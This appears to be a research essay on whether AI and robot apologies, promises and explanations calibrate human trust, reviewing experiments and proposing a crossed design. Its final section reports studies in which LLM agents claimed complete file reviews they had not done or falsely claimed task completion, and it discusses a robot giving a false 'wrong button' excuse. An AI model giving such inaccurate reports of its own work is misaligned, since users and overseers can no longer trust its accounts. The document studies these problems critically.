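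A customer could sensibly continue with a chatbot that they expect to fail. Suppose another attempt with the chatbot takes one minute and reaching a person takes six. Trying the chatbot first saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six, or about 17%. Continued use would then be almost no evidence of the customer's trust. The chatbot would need a higher chance of success if it might also cancel the wrong order. Irlenbusch argues more generally that calibration "cannot be inferred from use, acceptance, disclosure, or delegation alone". Konopka and Wiesche's comparison would be more informative if it included, for each repair, the share of customers who continued and then got what they wanted.

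Preferences are an even less direct measure of calibration. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people about rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. Participants generally preferred explanations, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had hallucinated (made something up). Users often can't spot hallucinations themselves, so a true explanation would be especially valuable in those cases. It would also be hard to provide, because a language model explaining its own mistake may make up the explanation too. An invented explanation could please users as much as a true one.

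### Admitting mistakes during a LEGO build

Most of these studies took place on a screen. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) instead had people build LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant based on a language model. They wanted to know whether repairs that work for chatbots also work when people handle real objects, and whether timing matters. Communicating mistakes significantly raised trust compared with no repair, and early repair tended to be more effective than late repair. Klein and colleagues infer that communicating failure, whatever the timing, is important for an "appropriate calibration of trust".

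The abstract reports that trust was higher with communication than without it, but it does not compare trust with the assistant's accuracy, so it does not show that calibration improved. Higher trust is better calibrated only if the builders who received no repair trusted the assistant too little. They may have, since someone who has just taken a car apart because of a wrong instruction could easily underestimate the assistant. But their trust may also have matched its accuracy, in which case the messages made calibration worse.

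An honest report of mistakes should sometimes reduce trust. Suppose an assistant gives a builder 20 instructions, three of them wrong, and the builder notices only one error. To the builder, the assistant seems to be right 95% of the time. If it then admits all three mistakes, the builder should lower that estimate to 85%, the correct figure. A study that measures trust level would record this as a failed repair, although the builder's estimate was ten points too high and is now correct.

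If the builder had already noticed all three errors, the estimate would stay at 85% after the assistant admitted them. Trust could still reasonably rise a little, because an assistant that detects its own mistakes is easier to work with than one that doesn't. To check whether this explains the rise in the LEGO study, researchers would need to know which errors the builders had noticed and whether the assistant's reports were complete.

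There is still a good case for communicating early, as there was with the kitchen robot that admitted handing over the wrong ingredient. A builder who hears about a misplaced brick at once can move it before building on top of it, but one who hears later may have to take half the car apart. This benefit doesn't depend on trust, and researchers can easily measure it in a LEGO build by counting the wrong instructions people followed, the bricks they had to move and the errors left in the finished car.

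## When the failure is a broken commitment, not an error

In most of these experiments, the robot or program got something wrong. A system can also fail by breaking a commitment, or by putting another aim ahead of the person it works with, even if it makes no errors. Researchers call an error a violation of competence and a broken commitment a violation of integrity. Students in Quinn's taxi experiment trusted the program less when it admitted sending customers to someone else, and its accuracy couldn't explain why. A test of calibration for this kind of failure therefore needs to compare trust with some record other than accuracy.

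### A broken promise in a competitive game

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, had 82 people play a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Over ten one-minute rounds, the players shot asteroids for points. Players occasionally received a power-up, which they could use to either blast every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the opponent's ship for 15 seconds. Blasting earned players about 90 points on average and immobilising about 58, so the main reason to immobilise the opponent was to frustrate them.

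Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant. It then received a power-up and immobilised them anyway. It told half the participants that it had hit the wrong button, which presented the breach as a lapse of competence. To the others it said "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied having pressed the button. Participants received power-ups of their own in rounds 4, 6 and 9, and rated their trust only after the game.

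| What Echo said | Immobilised Echo at the first chance | Trust in Echo (1 to 7) | Agreed that Echo had lied (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, then apology | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| Wrong button, then denial | 6 of 21 (29%) | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| "Yes!", then apology | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| "Yes!", then denial | 12 of 20 (60%) | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

(The two figures marked "about" follow from the other averages in the study.)

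When Echo claimed to have made a mistake, people who heard an apology trusted it significantly more than people who heard a denial. When it had gloated, trust was slightly but not significantly higher after the denial. Kim and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2004 with a human accountant applying for a job. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology if the accusation was not knowing the tax code, but more after a denial if it was deliberately filing a client's taxes wrongly.

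The group that heard Echo gloat and then deny it retaliated most, yet its trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other three groups. Sebo and colleagues suggest that an immediate urge to retaliate had given way to calmer reflection by the time of the questionnaire. How participants used later power-ups supports this. Among everyone who had heard Echo gloat, 45% immobilised it at the first chance but only about 19% did at the next two, which is close to the rate among people who had heard it claim a mistake.

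Immobilising Echo is a poor measure of distrust. Blasting the asteroids brought more points whether or not Echo kept its promise, so people could choose the blaster without relying on the robot. Many who immobilised Echo mentioned retaliation as a reason, so their choice is clearer evidence of a wish to punish it than of what they expected it to do next.

### What could take the place of reliability

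One candidate is the share of promises kept. De Visser and colleagues describe a formal way of writing down an agreement that makes this easy to count. It names a debtor, a creditor, a condition, and what the debtor owes the creditor once the condition is met. Echo owed its opponent restraint whenever it received a power-up. The rate is then

promise-keeping rate = commitments kept ÷ commitments whose condition arose

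Echo broke its promise in round 3 and kept it in round 8. Keeping one promise in two is consistent with almost any long-run rate. The rate was also the same in all four groups, so it can't explain why their trust differed.

Trust could also be compared with the robot's policy, since experimenters can read a robot's program but can't look up whether a person intends to keep a promise. Echo was programmed to immobilise its opponent in round 3 and not to do so again. Anyone who expected another breach after round 3 therefore trusted Echo too little on that point, however sensible their suspicion was. The experiment can't show how many people expected one, because the researchers didn't ask for a forecast.

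A robot's honesty can also be checked against what it did, and participants' ratings didn't match it. After gloating, the Echo that apologised truthfully admitted that it had broken its promise. The Echo that issued a denial broke its promise and then made a false statement, yet people agreed less strongly that it had lied. The most trusted version said it had pressed the wrong button, though it was programmed to make that choice. Participants couldn't see the program, so their ratings may have been fair given what they heard. But a designer who aimed for the highest trust would choose the false excuse over the truthful apology. Sebo and colleagues urge caution about this, because presenting an integrity failure as a mistake may mislead people about a robot's abilities and intentions.

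### How much one breach should matter

*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) examines whether a moral failure and a performance failure of the same magnitude affect trust in a robot equally. It cites work by Clark and colleagues stating that integrity failures reduce trust in automation more than performance failures do. The larger drop can be warranted even when the losses are equal, because a deliberate breach can be much better evidence of what the robot will do next.

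In an invented example, someone expects a robot to keep 93% of its promises. If robots break promises only by accident, careful ones keep 95% and clumsy ones 75%. If they break promises by choice, committed ones keep 98% and opportunistic ones 50%. In both cases, the person starts out 90% sure the robot is the better type, then updates by Bayes' rule.

| Expected chance that the robot keeps its next promise | Breaches are accidents | Breaches are choices |
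|---|---|---|
| At the start | 93% | 93% |
| After one broken promise | 88% | 63% |
| After one broken and one kept | 89% | 70% |

The same event lowers a sensible person's expectation by 5 points in one case and 30 in the other. Sebo and colleagues cite research showing that people weigh evidence about each other in a similar way. People remember a student for the one exam she cheated in, but don't think less of a great mathematician for a slip in addition. A steep fall in trust after a deliberate breach may therefore be well calibrated, and a promise that "it won't happen again" is only weak evidence that trust should recover.

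### Judging skill and honesty separately

People seem to distinguish between the two kinds of failure. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025) tested apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory. Participants played collaborative games with a humanoid Pepper robot that either played badly or cheated (Melot Chesnel, master's thesis, 2024). Cheating reduced moral trust more, and playing badly reduced performance trust more.

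Trust fell most on the dimension that matched the robot's conduct, which is evidence of what Lee and See call functional specificity. To test whether either fall was the right size, the experimenters would need to compare people's expectations with how often the robot went on to cheat or play badly.

People with a strong general tendency to trust robots were more receptive to apologies. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf suggest that robots should assess this tendency in order to keep people cooperating. That could help someone who would otherwise give up on a good robot, but it would also aim apologies at the people most easily swayed by them, whether or not the robot had stopped cheating.

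### A robot that puts the mission first

Outside a game, a robot is more likely to harm someone's interests through a trade-off than by cheating. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested such a trade-off in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, in which 44 students each completed two simulated military missions. A virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, gave them directions to avoid hidden explosives. The first instruction took them safely around an explosive, but after the second, one went off a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner later said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

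Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity from 1 to 5.

| Explanation and dimension | After the success | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chosen risk: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
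| Chosen risk: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chosen risk: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The results did not differ significantly between human and robotic partners. On a recovery score, the sensor explanation fully restored perceived benevolence, while the choice explanation reduced it further. Students who heard about the choice had learned that their partner would trade their safety for time, so they should have lowered their estimate of how far it acted in their interest. Kox and colleagues accept that such a fall can be useful, since the aim is to calibrate trust rather than maximize it.

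The rise in ability ratings after the sensor explanation is harder to justify. A sensor too weak to find one explosive may well miss the next, and nobody had replaced it. Some students' written answers separated the partner from its sensor. That makes sense for a soldier carrying a device, but a robot's sensor is part of the robot. Someone deciding where to walk needs to know whether the whole system can find explosives.

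The experiment can't show how students would have acted on these beliefs. They had to follow their partner, and they gave their last ratings before learning whether its third instruction was safe. The partner revealed its priorities only after the explosion. Kox and colleagues suggest stating these priorities before the mission, which would let people form the right expectation before they take the risk.

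### Goodwill as a reserve

De Visser and colleagues propose that a team's future depends partly on relationship equity, an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill two partners feel towards each other. Positive acts increase this equity and negative acts reduce it. A pair with high equity may get through a failure that would damage the relationship of a pair with negative equity. The theory also predicts that partners will work together informally when equity is high and want explicit agreements when it is low. It draws on research into couples and on studies of teams that link the ratio of positive to negative behaviour to satisfaction and performance.

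Such a reserve of trust could be worth protecting. In her dissertation, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (2025), Kox notes that too little trust makes people monitor their teammates inefficiently and spreads the workload unevenly. A long record of good conduct is also a sound reason not to give one failure too much weight.

However, equity can grow without any improvement in conduct. Suppose each positive act adds one point and each negative act subtracts one. If a robot breaks ten promises and apologizes ten times, and each apology counts as a positive act, its balance ends where it began.

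De Visser and colleagues suggest treating equity as the area under a graph of the running balance, so the order of events also matters. Three positive acts followed by three negative ones give balances of 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 9. The reverse order gives −9, so a robot that is getting worse has far more equity than one that is improving.

The theory predicts that well-calibrated trust will build goodwill and that miscalibrated trust will reduce it. To test this, researchers would have to measure both calibration and goodwill.

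### Trust as more than a forecast

The best case for measuring trust level rests on the difference between trusting someone and predicting what they will do. A shopkeeper may know that a supplier breaks every second promise, and predict the deliveries perfectly, without trusting the supplier. Sebo and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, whether or not one can monitor them. Someone who has lost that willingness may feel betrayed, and predicting the next breach more accurately won't remove that feeling. A trust rating can at least show whether the feeling has faded.

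Players can also become reliable because they expect each other to be. Suppose two players each keep a promise not to immobilise the other as long as they expect the other to keep it too. Both will keep their promises if they expect this of each other, and both will break them if they don't. Their expectations are correct in either case, so they are equally well calibrated. But at the averages in Sebo and colleagues' game, players would gain about 90 points from each power-up if both kept their promises and about 58 if both broke them. An apology that led a pair to start keeping their promises would therefore help both players without improving their calibration.

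Participants' own promises to Echo suggest that commitments can affect behaviour in this way. Twenty people agreed that they had promised not to immobilise the robot, and 18 of them never did, even though Echo had broken its own promise. Of the other 62 participants, 32 never immobilised it. Sebo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who promised may simply have been more trusting.

Psychologists can study how an apology works without deciding whether anyone should accept it. Sebo and colleagues asked whether a pattern seen between people also holds with robots, and Kox and colleagues asked which explanation affects which belief. Both groups could answer their questions without a figure for reliability.

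### Where counting conduct works, and where it runs out

The fact that trust has several parts doesn't rule out calibration, because experimenters can compare each part with the matching conduct.

| Part of trust | Question for the participant | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | How many of its next ten warnings will be right? | Share of warnings that are right |
| Promise-keeping | How many of its next ten promises will it keep? | Share of promises kept when they fall due |
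| Honesty | How many of its next ten accounts of a failure will be true? | Share of accounts that are true |
| Benevolence | In ten choices between speed and your safety, how often will it choose safety? | Share of choices that favour safety |

This works well for a robot that faces the same kind of commitment many times, especially when experimenters can inspect its program. It also helps with the argument from cooperation. An apology that leads to mutual restraint does good only if the robot then shows restraint, and researchers can count how often it does. If Echo had been programmed to immobilise its opponent at every chance, persuading people to trust it would only have exposed them to another breach.

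A simple promise-keeping rate is less useful when promises differ in importance. A robot that keeps 99 trivial promises and breaks the one that mattered has a rate of 99%. Experimenters would need to test the robot in situations where breaking a promise helps it achieve its programmed goal, and report those results separately. Outside the laboratory, such situations may be too rare to give a reliable estimate.

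Data can't settle a disagreement about what the robot ought to do. A scout might correctly predict that a robot will choose the faster, riskier route nine times out of ten and still refuse to trust it. Kox and colleagues suggest that soldiers, who may have learned to put the mission before their own safety, would object less than the students did. The two groups could hold equally accurate beliefs about the robot's choices and still judge its benevolence differently. Kox concedes in the dissertation that calibration will never be perfect, partly because an agent's trustworthiness isn't perfectly defined.

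It is also unclear whose integrity people are rating. Kox and colleagues argue that a robot has no intentions of its own and that its priorities are those of its designers. A low benevolence rating may therefore be a judgement of the company, in which case researchers would need to check it against how the company behaves across all its products.

Conduct records also don't show what people are owed after a breach. If a robot cheats someone out of points, giving the points back is fair even if it changes nobody's expectations. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's study, denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, which is a good reason to avoid denials whatever their effect on calibration. But less discomfort after an apology isn't evidence that the robot will stop cheating.

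## An experiment in which the repaired system may still be unreliable

An apology can help users if the system has improved and mislead them if it hasn't, so an experiment on trust repair should include both cases. No published experiment appears to have assigned the two cases at random. Pareek and colleagues always restored their AI's accuracy after the repair message, while the warehouse robot and the taxi program never improved. The design described here includes both cases. Nobody has run it, but nearly every part comes from a published study.

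### What earlier studies varied

*AI Apology*, which covers research from 2020 to 2023, found no study in which a system promised to do better and then did. One experiment by Fratczak and colleagues allowed for a change in behaviour. After an accident, a robot asked people whether they were okay, and it would have worked more slowly for anyone who said no. Everyone said yes, so the robot never slowed down.

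The review also describes an experiment by Albayram and colleagues in which a system told some people "I promise to do better next time" and others "I cannot do better than this". The promise raised trust significantly more at first, but trust dropped substantially once the system failed to improve. The admission, which was true, brought no comparable gain in trust, but it caused much less frustration and people found it more believable. If the experiment had ended with the first rating, the promise would have looked like the better message.

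Two other studies in the review measured something closer to calibration. Jensen and Khan tested a warning that poor images might make the system less accurate in the next round. People's trust became slightly more appropriate, though the evidence was marginal, and they rated the system's integrity higher. Natarajan and Gombolay found that blaming the user failed to repair trust but reduced overtrust and inappropriate compliance.

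*CRiDiT* compares corrections that improved a machine with explanations that left it unchanged. When people trusted the machine too much, corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases. Explanations narrowed it in one of four cases and raised people's trust in three. These counts are very small, and part of the difference arises because improving a machine narrows the gap even if trust doesn't change. Still, the explanations show how a message can increase trust that is already too high.

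*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that a chatbot kept its credibility when it corrected its own error, but lost some when a webpage or another chatbot made the correction. The paper suggests that an outside correction gives no evidence that the chatbot has changed.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, none of which used a formal calibration analysis. In one of them, by Klingbeil and colleagues, after an AI made errors, people's reliance on it fell less than their trust ratings. Fike and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure behaviour repeatedly, because a single error reveals little about how reliance develops.

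Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan an experiment that crosses a humorous or generic apology with a mild or severe error. Severity describes the failure people have already seen, so to find out whether the recovered trust is deserved, the researchers would also need to vary how often the robot is right after it apologises.

### Six groups

Participants decide which of two colours covers more of each picture, with advice from an AI. The task is quick, so they can see plenty of right and wrong advice. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues used a colour task to study how trust changes as reliability rises or falls, and varied the reliability of the advice over 300 trials.

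The experimenters make the pictures difficult enough that people working alone are right about 65% of the time. Participants should therefore usually follow an AI that is right 80% of the time and ignore one that is right 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are only two possible answers.

The experiment has four stages:

1. The AI is right on 16 of the first 20 pictures (80%).
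2. It is right on 10 of the next 20 (50%).
3. Participants read an apology, a promise to do better, or no message.
4. On the last 40 pictures, the AI returns to 80% accuracy for half the participants and stays at 50% for the rest.

The experiment randomly assigns participants both a message and a later AI accuracy, which produces six groups. On each picture, participants give a first answer, see the AI's advice and give a final answer. This provides the counts needed to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

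Before and after each block of pictures, participants estimate how many of the AI's next ten answers will be right. They also make this estimate right after the message and ten pictures into the last block. They fill in a trust questionnaire too, but it can't replace the estimate. *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, a study of unmanned ground vehicles, reports preliminary results in which promises repaired people's view of a vehicle's benevolence but not of its ability.

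*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes trust in a system as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Random assignment allows researchers to test this, because they can separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the message. For each message, they calculate:

interaction = (message − no message, where accuracy recovered) − (message − no message, where it didn't)

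Each bracket is the difference between two groups' average estimates. A good repair raises estimates where accuracy has recovered and doesn't change them where it hasn't, so its interaction is positive. A message that raises estimates by 10 points in both cases has an interaction of zero, but the average rise can't distinguish it from a good repair.

### Two messages with the same recovery score

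Suppose participants estimate the AI's accuracy at 80% after the first block and 50% after the second. The next table gives invented average estimates after ten pictures of the last block. The AI has been right on eight of those ten pictures for participants whose AI recovered and on five for the others.

| | Estimate if accuracy is back at 80% | Estimate if accuracy is still 50% | Recovery score across both | Average error across both |
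|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 62% | 54% | 27% | 11 points |
| Apology | 66% | 66% | 53% | 15 points |
| Promise | 78% | 54% | 53% | 3 points |

The apology and the promise both bring the average estimate to 66%, regaining 16 of the 30 points lost. But compared with no message, the apology raises estimates by 4 points where the system's accuracy has recovered and by 12 where it hasn't, an interaction of −8. The promise raises them by 16 points where accuracy has recovered and not at all where it hasn't, an interaction of +16. The apology increases the error in people's estimates, and the promise reduces it.

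The same promise could have different effects in the two cases because it gives people something to check. They might read the next few answers closely to see whether the AI keeps its promise, while people who heard an apology might consider the problem resolved. Real results could be the opposite, and the same calculation would show that.

An experiment with only one level of later accuracy could lead researchers to choose the wrong message. If the AI's accuracy always stayed at 50%, the recovery score would be 53% for the apology and 13% for the promise. The apology would appear to work four times as well, although users who received it would be overestimating the faulty system's accuracy by 16 points.

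The results from the six groups also show that the best choice depends on how often real systems recover. The averages in the table assume that half do. If nine in ten recover, the average error is 14.2 points with the apology and 16.6 with no message, so the apology helps. The errors are equal when 75% recover. An apology that does harm when an AI sends it after every error could therefore help when a developer sends it only after engineers have fixed the fault.

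### Why a message sent in every case tells users nothing

A repair message is evidence that a system has improved only if users are more likely to see it when the system has improved than when it hasn't. Bayes' rule gives how much the message should change a user's expectations. Suppose a fault has reduced an AI's accuracy from 80% to 50%, and there is an even chance that engineers have fixed it. Before any message, a user should expect the AI to be right 65% of the time, the average of 80% and 50%.

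Now suppose the AI sends a message in 90% of the cases where the fault is fixed and 30% of the cases where it isn't. For a user who receives the message:

chance of a fix = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

expected accuracy = 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%

If the AI sends the message equally often in both cases, the two rates cancel out and the chance of a fix stays at 50%.

| How often the AI sends the message | Chance of a fix after the message | Expected accuracy after the message | Expected accuracy without the message |
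|---|---|---|---|
| 90% if fixed, 30% if not | 75% | 72.5% | 53.75% |
| 60% if fixed, 60% if not | 50% | 65% | 65% |

The last column shows that when the message is informative, not receiving it is informative too. In the first row, the 60% of users who receive the message should raise their estimate and the 40% who don't should lower theirs, which leaves the average at 65%. If users start with the right odds, an informative message shifts trust towards reliable systems without raising trust overall. If average trust rises, either users were too pessimistic beforehand or something other than information persuaded them.

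Some real AI systems send the same message whatever has happened. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with tools) that report the result when they finish. Two of the four agent designs always reported success on completion. Because their reports contained no information about whether they had succeeded, Advani left them out of the analysis of self-assessment.

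Economists study this problem in people too. Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, models apologies in games where players have imperfect information about each other. "Cheap talk" usually means statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make, and *AI Apology* applies the term to apologies that create an expectation of improvement without a matching change in behaviour. Cheap talk can still persuade people. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Explaining Cheap Signals and Trust Re-Extension*, note that people known to have breached trust often regain it with promises and apologies.

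The messages in the crossed experiment are uninformative by design, because a random draw decides which AI systems recover, and a recovery follows a promise exactly as often as it follows silence. Right after reading the promise, participants in both accuracy groups have seen the same things, so their estimates can differ only by chance. A systematic difference between the groups can appear only once the AI gives new answers. Any rise in the estimates before then measures how persuasive the promise is, though it may still be reasonable for participants who know from experience that promises usually mean something.

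The experiment therefore needs a second part that tests whether people can use an informative message. The researchers could assign 200 people to an AI that has recovered and 200 to one that hasn't, then show 180 of the first group and 60 of the second a notice saying that a check found the fault fixed. Of the 240 people who see the notice, 75% would have a recovered AI. If the researchers explain these rates in advance, estimates of the AI's reliability should average about 72.5% among people who see the notice and 54% among those who don't. Estimates of 80% after the notice would show that people were treating a fallible check as proof.

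### Feedback, pay and when to ask

Participants need to see the right answer after each picture, or they will hardly notice whether the AI has recovered. Without feedback, their main clue is how often the AI agrees with them. If their errors are independent of the AI's, a person who is right 65% of the time will agree with the AI on 59% of pictures when the AI is 80% accurate and on 50% when it is 50% accurate, a difference of less than one agreement over ten pictures.

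But many real users get no feedback. Pareek and colleagues, who gave none, cite research in which people with no sign of an AI's performance tended to over-rely on it whatever its accuracy. A second version of the experiment, without feedback, would show how long a false message keeps misleading people who can't check it. The crossed messages would probably have interactions near zero in this version, because participants would have so little evidence to respond to. Only a message that depended on the system's condition could improve their calibration much.

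Pay should reward accuracy rather than trust. Participants could earn 5 pence for each correct final answer, plus up to 50 pence for each estimate of the next ten answers. The bonus could fall by 2 pence times the square of the error, so missing by one answer costs 2 pence and missing by three costs 18. Under this rule, people earn most on average by stating the number they expect. Researchers can score the estimate at the end of the experiment against ten further answers that the AI has already given.

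The later estimates matter as much as the one right after the message, because some users say their trust would depend on how the AI performs in future. About 20% of responses to a chatbot's apology for a hallucination in *Who's Sorry Now* expressed this view.

Even frequent estimates can miss the harm done between them. Suppose a promise makes a participant 95% sure that the AI has recovered to 80% accuracy, but the AI is still right only half the time. The participant, who is right 65% of the time alone, follows the AI until recovery seems less likely than not, because the AI's expected accuracy then drops below their own. Each right answer multiplies the odds of recovery by 1.6 (80% ÷ 50%), and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.4 (20% ÷ 50%). If right and wrong answers alternate, starting with a right one, the odds take 14 answers to fall from 19:1 to below even.

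The participant has then followed seven wrong answers. Someone who started at even odds would have stopped following the AI after the first two answers. By the end of the block, both would estimate the AI's accuracy at about 50%, so a single rating at that point would make the promise look harmless. The researchers should therefore count how often people follow wrong advice in each group of ten pictures, and note how often their own first answer had been right.

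### How many people to recruit

Detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting an average rise. Suppose people's estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The researchers need about 50 people in each of the six groups, or 300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the apology's average rise of 8 points in the invented results. They need about 200 in each group, or 1,200 in all, to have the same chance of detecting its 8-point interaction.

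An experiment with 300 people would have only a 29% chance of detecting the interaction. The most likely result would be a significant rise in trust and no significant interaction with the system's accuracy. Readers could easily conclude that the apology works equally well in both cases, when the experiment was too small to tell.

The researchers can recruit fewer people if they adjust for differences that existed before the message. If participants' estimates after the second block correlate at 0.6 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier estimates reduces the required number by 36%, to about 130 per group. A questionnaire on people's general tendency to trust automation may also help. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) asked people to rate their trust over 40 trials at several levels of reliability, and found that reliability and this tendency both predicted trust at the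 end.

Failing to find a significant rise doesn't show that a message is safe when the system hasn't improved. The researchers should decide in advance how large a rise would be acceptable, for example 5 points, and check that the data rule out anything larger. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends about 4 points either way. With 50, it extends about 8 points, so the data couldn't rule out a 5-point rise even if the groups had identical averages.

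Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, matters here because the experiment yields six estimates per person, questionnaire scores and several measures of reliance for each message. Researchers who chose among these results afterwards could report a high recovery score and leave out the interaction. The plan should name the interaction after ten pictures as the main test and the AI's programmed accuracy in the last block as the standard.

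The plan should also say which participants the researchers will exclude. They shouldn't exclude people for forgetting the message, as happened in the evacuation simulation, because people who read no message can't fail that check.

### False promises to participants

Half the people who read the promise will then work with an AI that the researchers have programmed not to improve. Experiments already mislead participants in this way. In one by Sebo and colleagues, for example, a robot claimed to have hit the wrong button. Misjudging a colour is harmless, but people who believe the false promise may lose some of their bonus.

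The researchers can limit the deception by telling everyone at the start that the AI's accuracy may change and that its statements about itself may be untrue. This warning will probably make participants more cautious than ordinary users and reduce the effect of the messages. But all six groups receive it, so the comparison between them remains fair. The researchers can also top up the pay of anyone whose AI didn't recover.

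At the end of the experiment, the researchers should ask participants whether they suspected anything, then explain that a random draw decided the AI's accuracy and let them withdraw their data. People who read the false promise need to know that the AI's failure to improve was scripted. Nesset and colleagues found that a broken promise lowered trust more than a general apology did, and without this explanation, participants might carry that distrust over to other AI systems.

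Participants whose AI did recover need the same explanation. They saw an AI promise to improve and then improve, so they could leave believing that such promises are reliable, even though the promise in the experiment had nothing to do with the recovery.

### Whether an unimproved system is artificial

Studies of AI agents suggest that testing a system that promises an improvement that hasn't happened would have practical value, although one could object that no sensible developer would let an AI do this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, then compared the agents' reports with records of which files the agents had opened.

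In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent read no distinctive line from at least one file. In 622 of those runs (80.4%), the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

A report that mentioned no gap was weak evidence that the agent had covered every file. The agents covered every file in 366 runs, or 32%, and 988 reports mentioned no gap. Even if all 366 full-coverage runs were among those 988, the absence of an admission raised the chance of full coverage from 32% to 37% at most. On these tasks, the reports were therefore nearly as uninformative as a promise assigned at random, though the proportions could differ on other tasks.

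Advani found a similar problem in 9,876 simulated customer service tasks. In about 36% of the failures, the agent claimed in its last message that it had completed the task. The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, in which the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may prevent false claims, though the telecom tasks may also have differed in other ways.

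These agents were reporting on their work, not apologising for an earlier failure. But "I have fixed it" is the same kind of claim as "I have finished", and relying on it carries the same risk. An experiment in which every promised repair works is at least as artificial as one in which some fail.

Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* that tightly scripted scenarios, often presented as online videos, limit what researchers can learn about trust in natural settings. This criticism applies to the whole design, since a colour task with a simulated AI is scripted. People may respond differently to an apology from a tool they have used for months, or when they could lose their job over a mistake.

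Wacquez and colleagues also question whether people's attitude to robots is trust. They argue that a robot can disappoint people but can't betray them, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. They suggest that treating a robot as a dependable tool is better described as reliance. If they are right, there is a stronger case for comparing people's expectations with the system's accuracy, because users of a tool mainly need to know how well it works.

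A more natural version could use a real coding agent. Participants would ask it to fix faults in a program, read its account of the repair and decide whether to accept the work or check it themselves. The researchers would run hidden tests to find out which repairs had worked. They could then calculate how often the agent claimed success when a repair had worked and when it had failed, and compare participants' confidence with the share of claimed repairs that had worked.

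This version would give up random assignment. The agent would probably fix easy faults more often and describe those repairs more clearly, so researchers couldn't tell whether people were responding to the message or to the difficulty of the fault. They could partly address this by randomly withholding the agent's message from some participants while leaving the repair unchanged. Comparing the two groups would show whether the message helps people accept sound repairs and reject failed ones.
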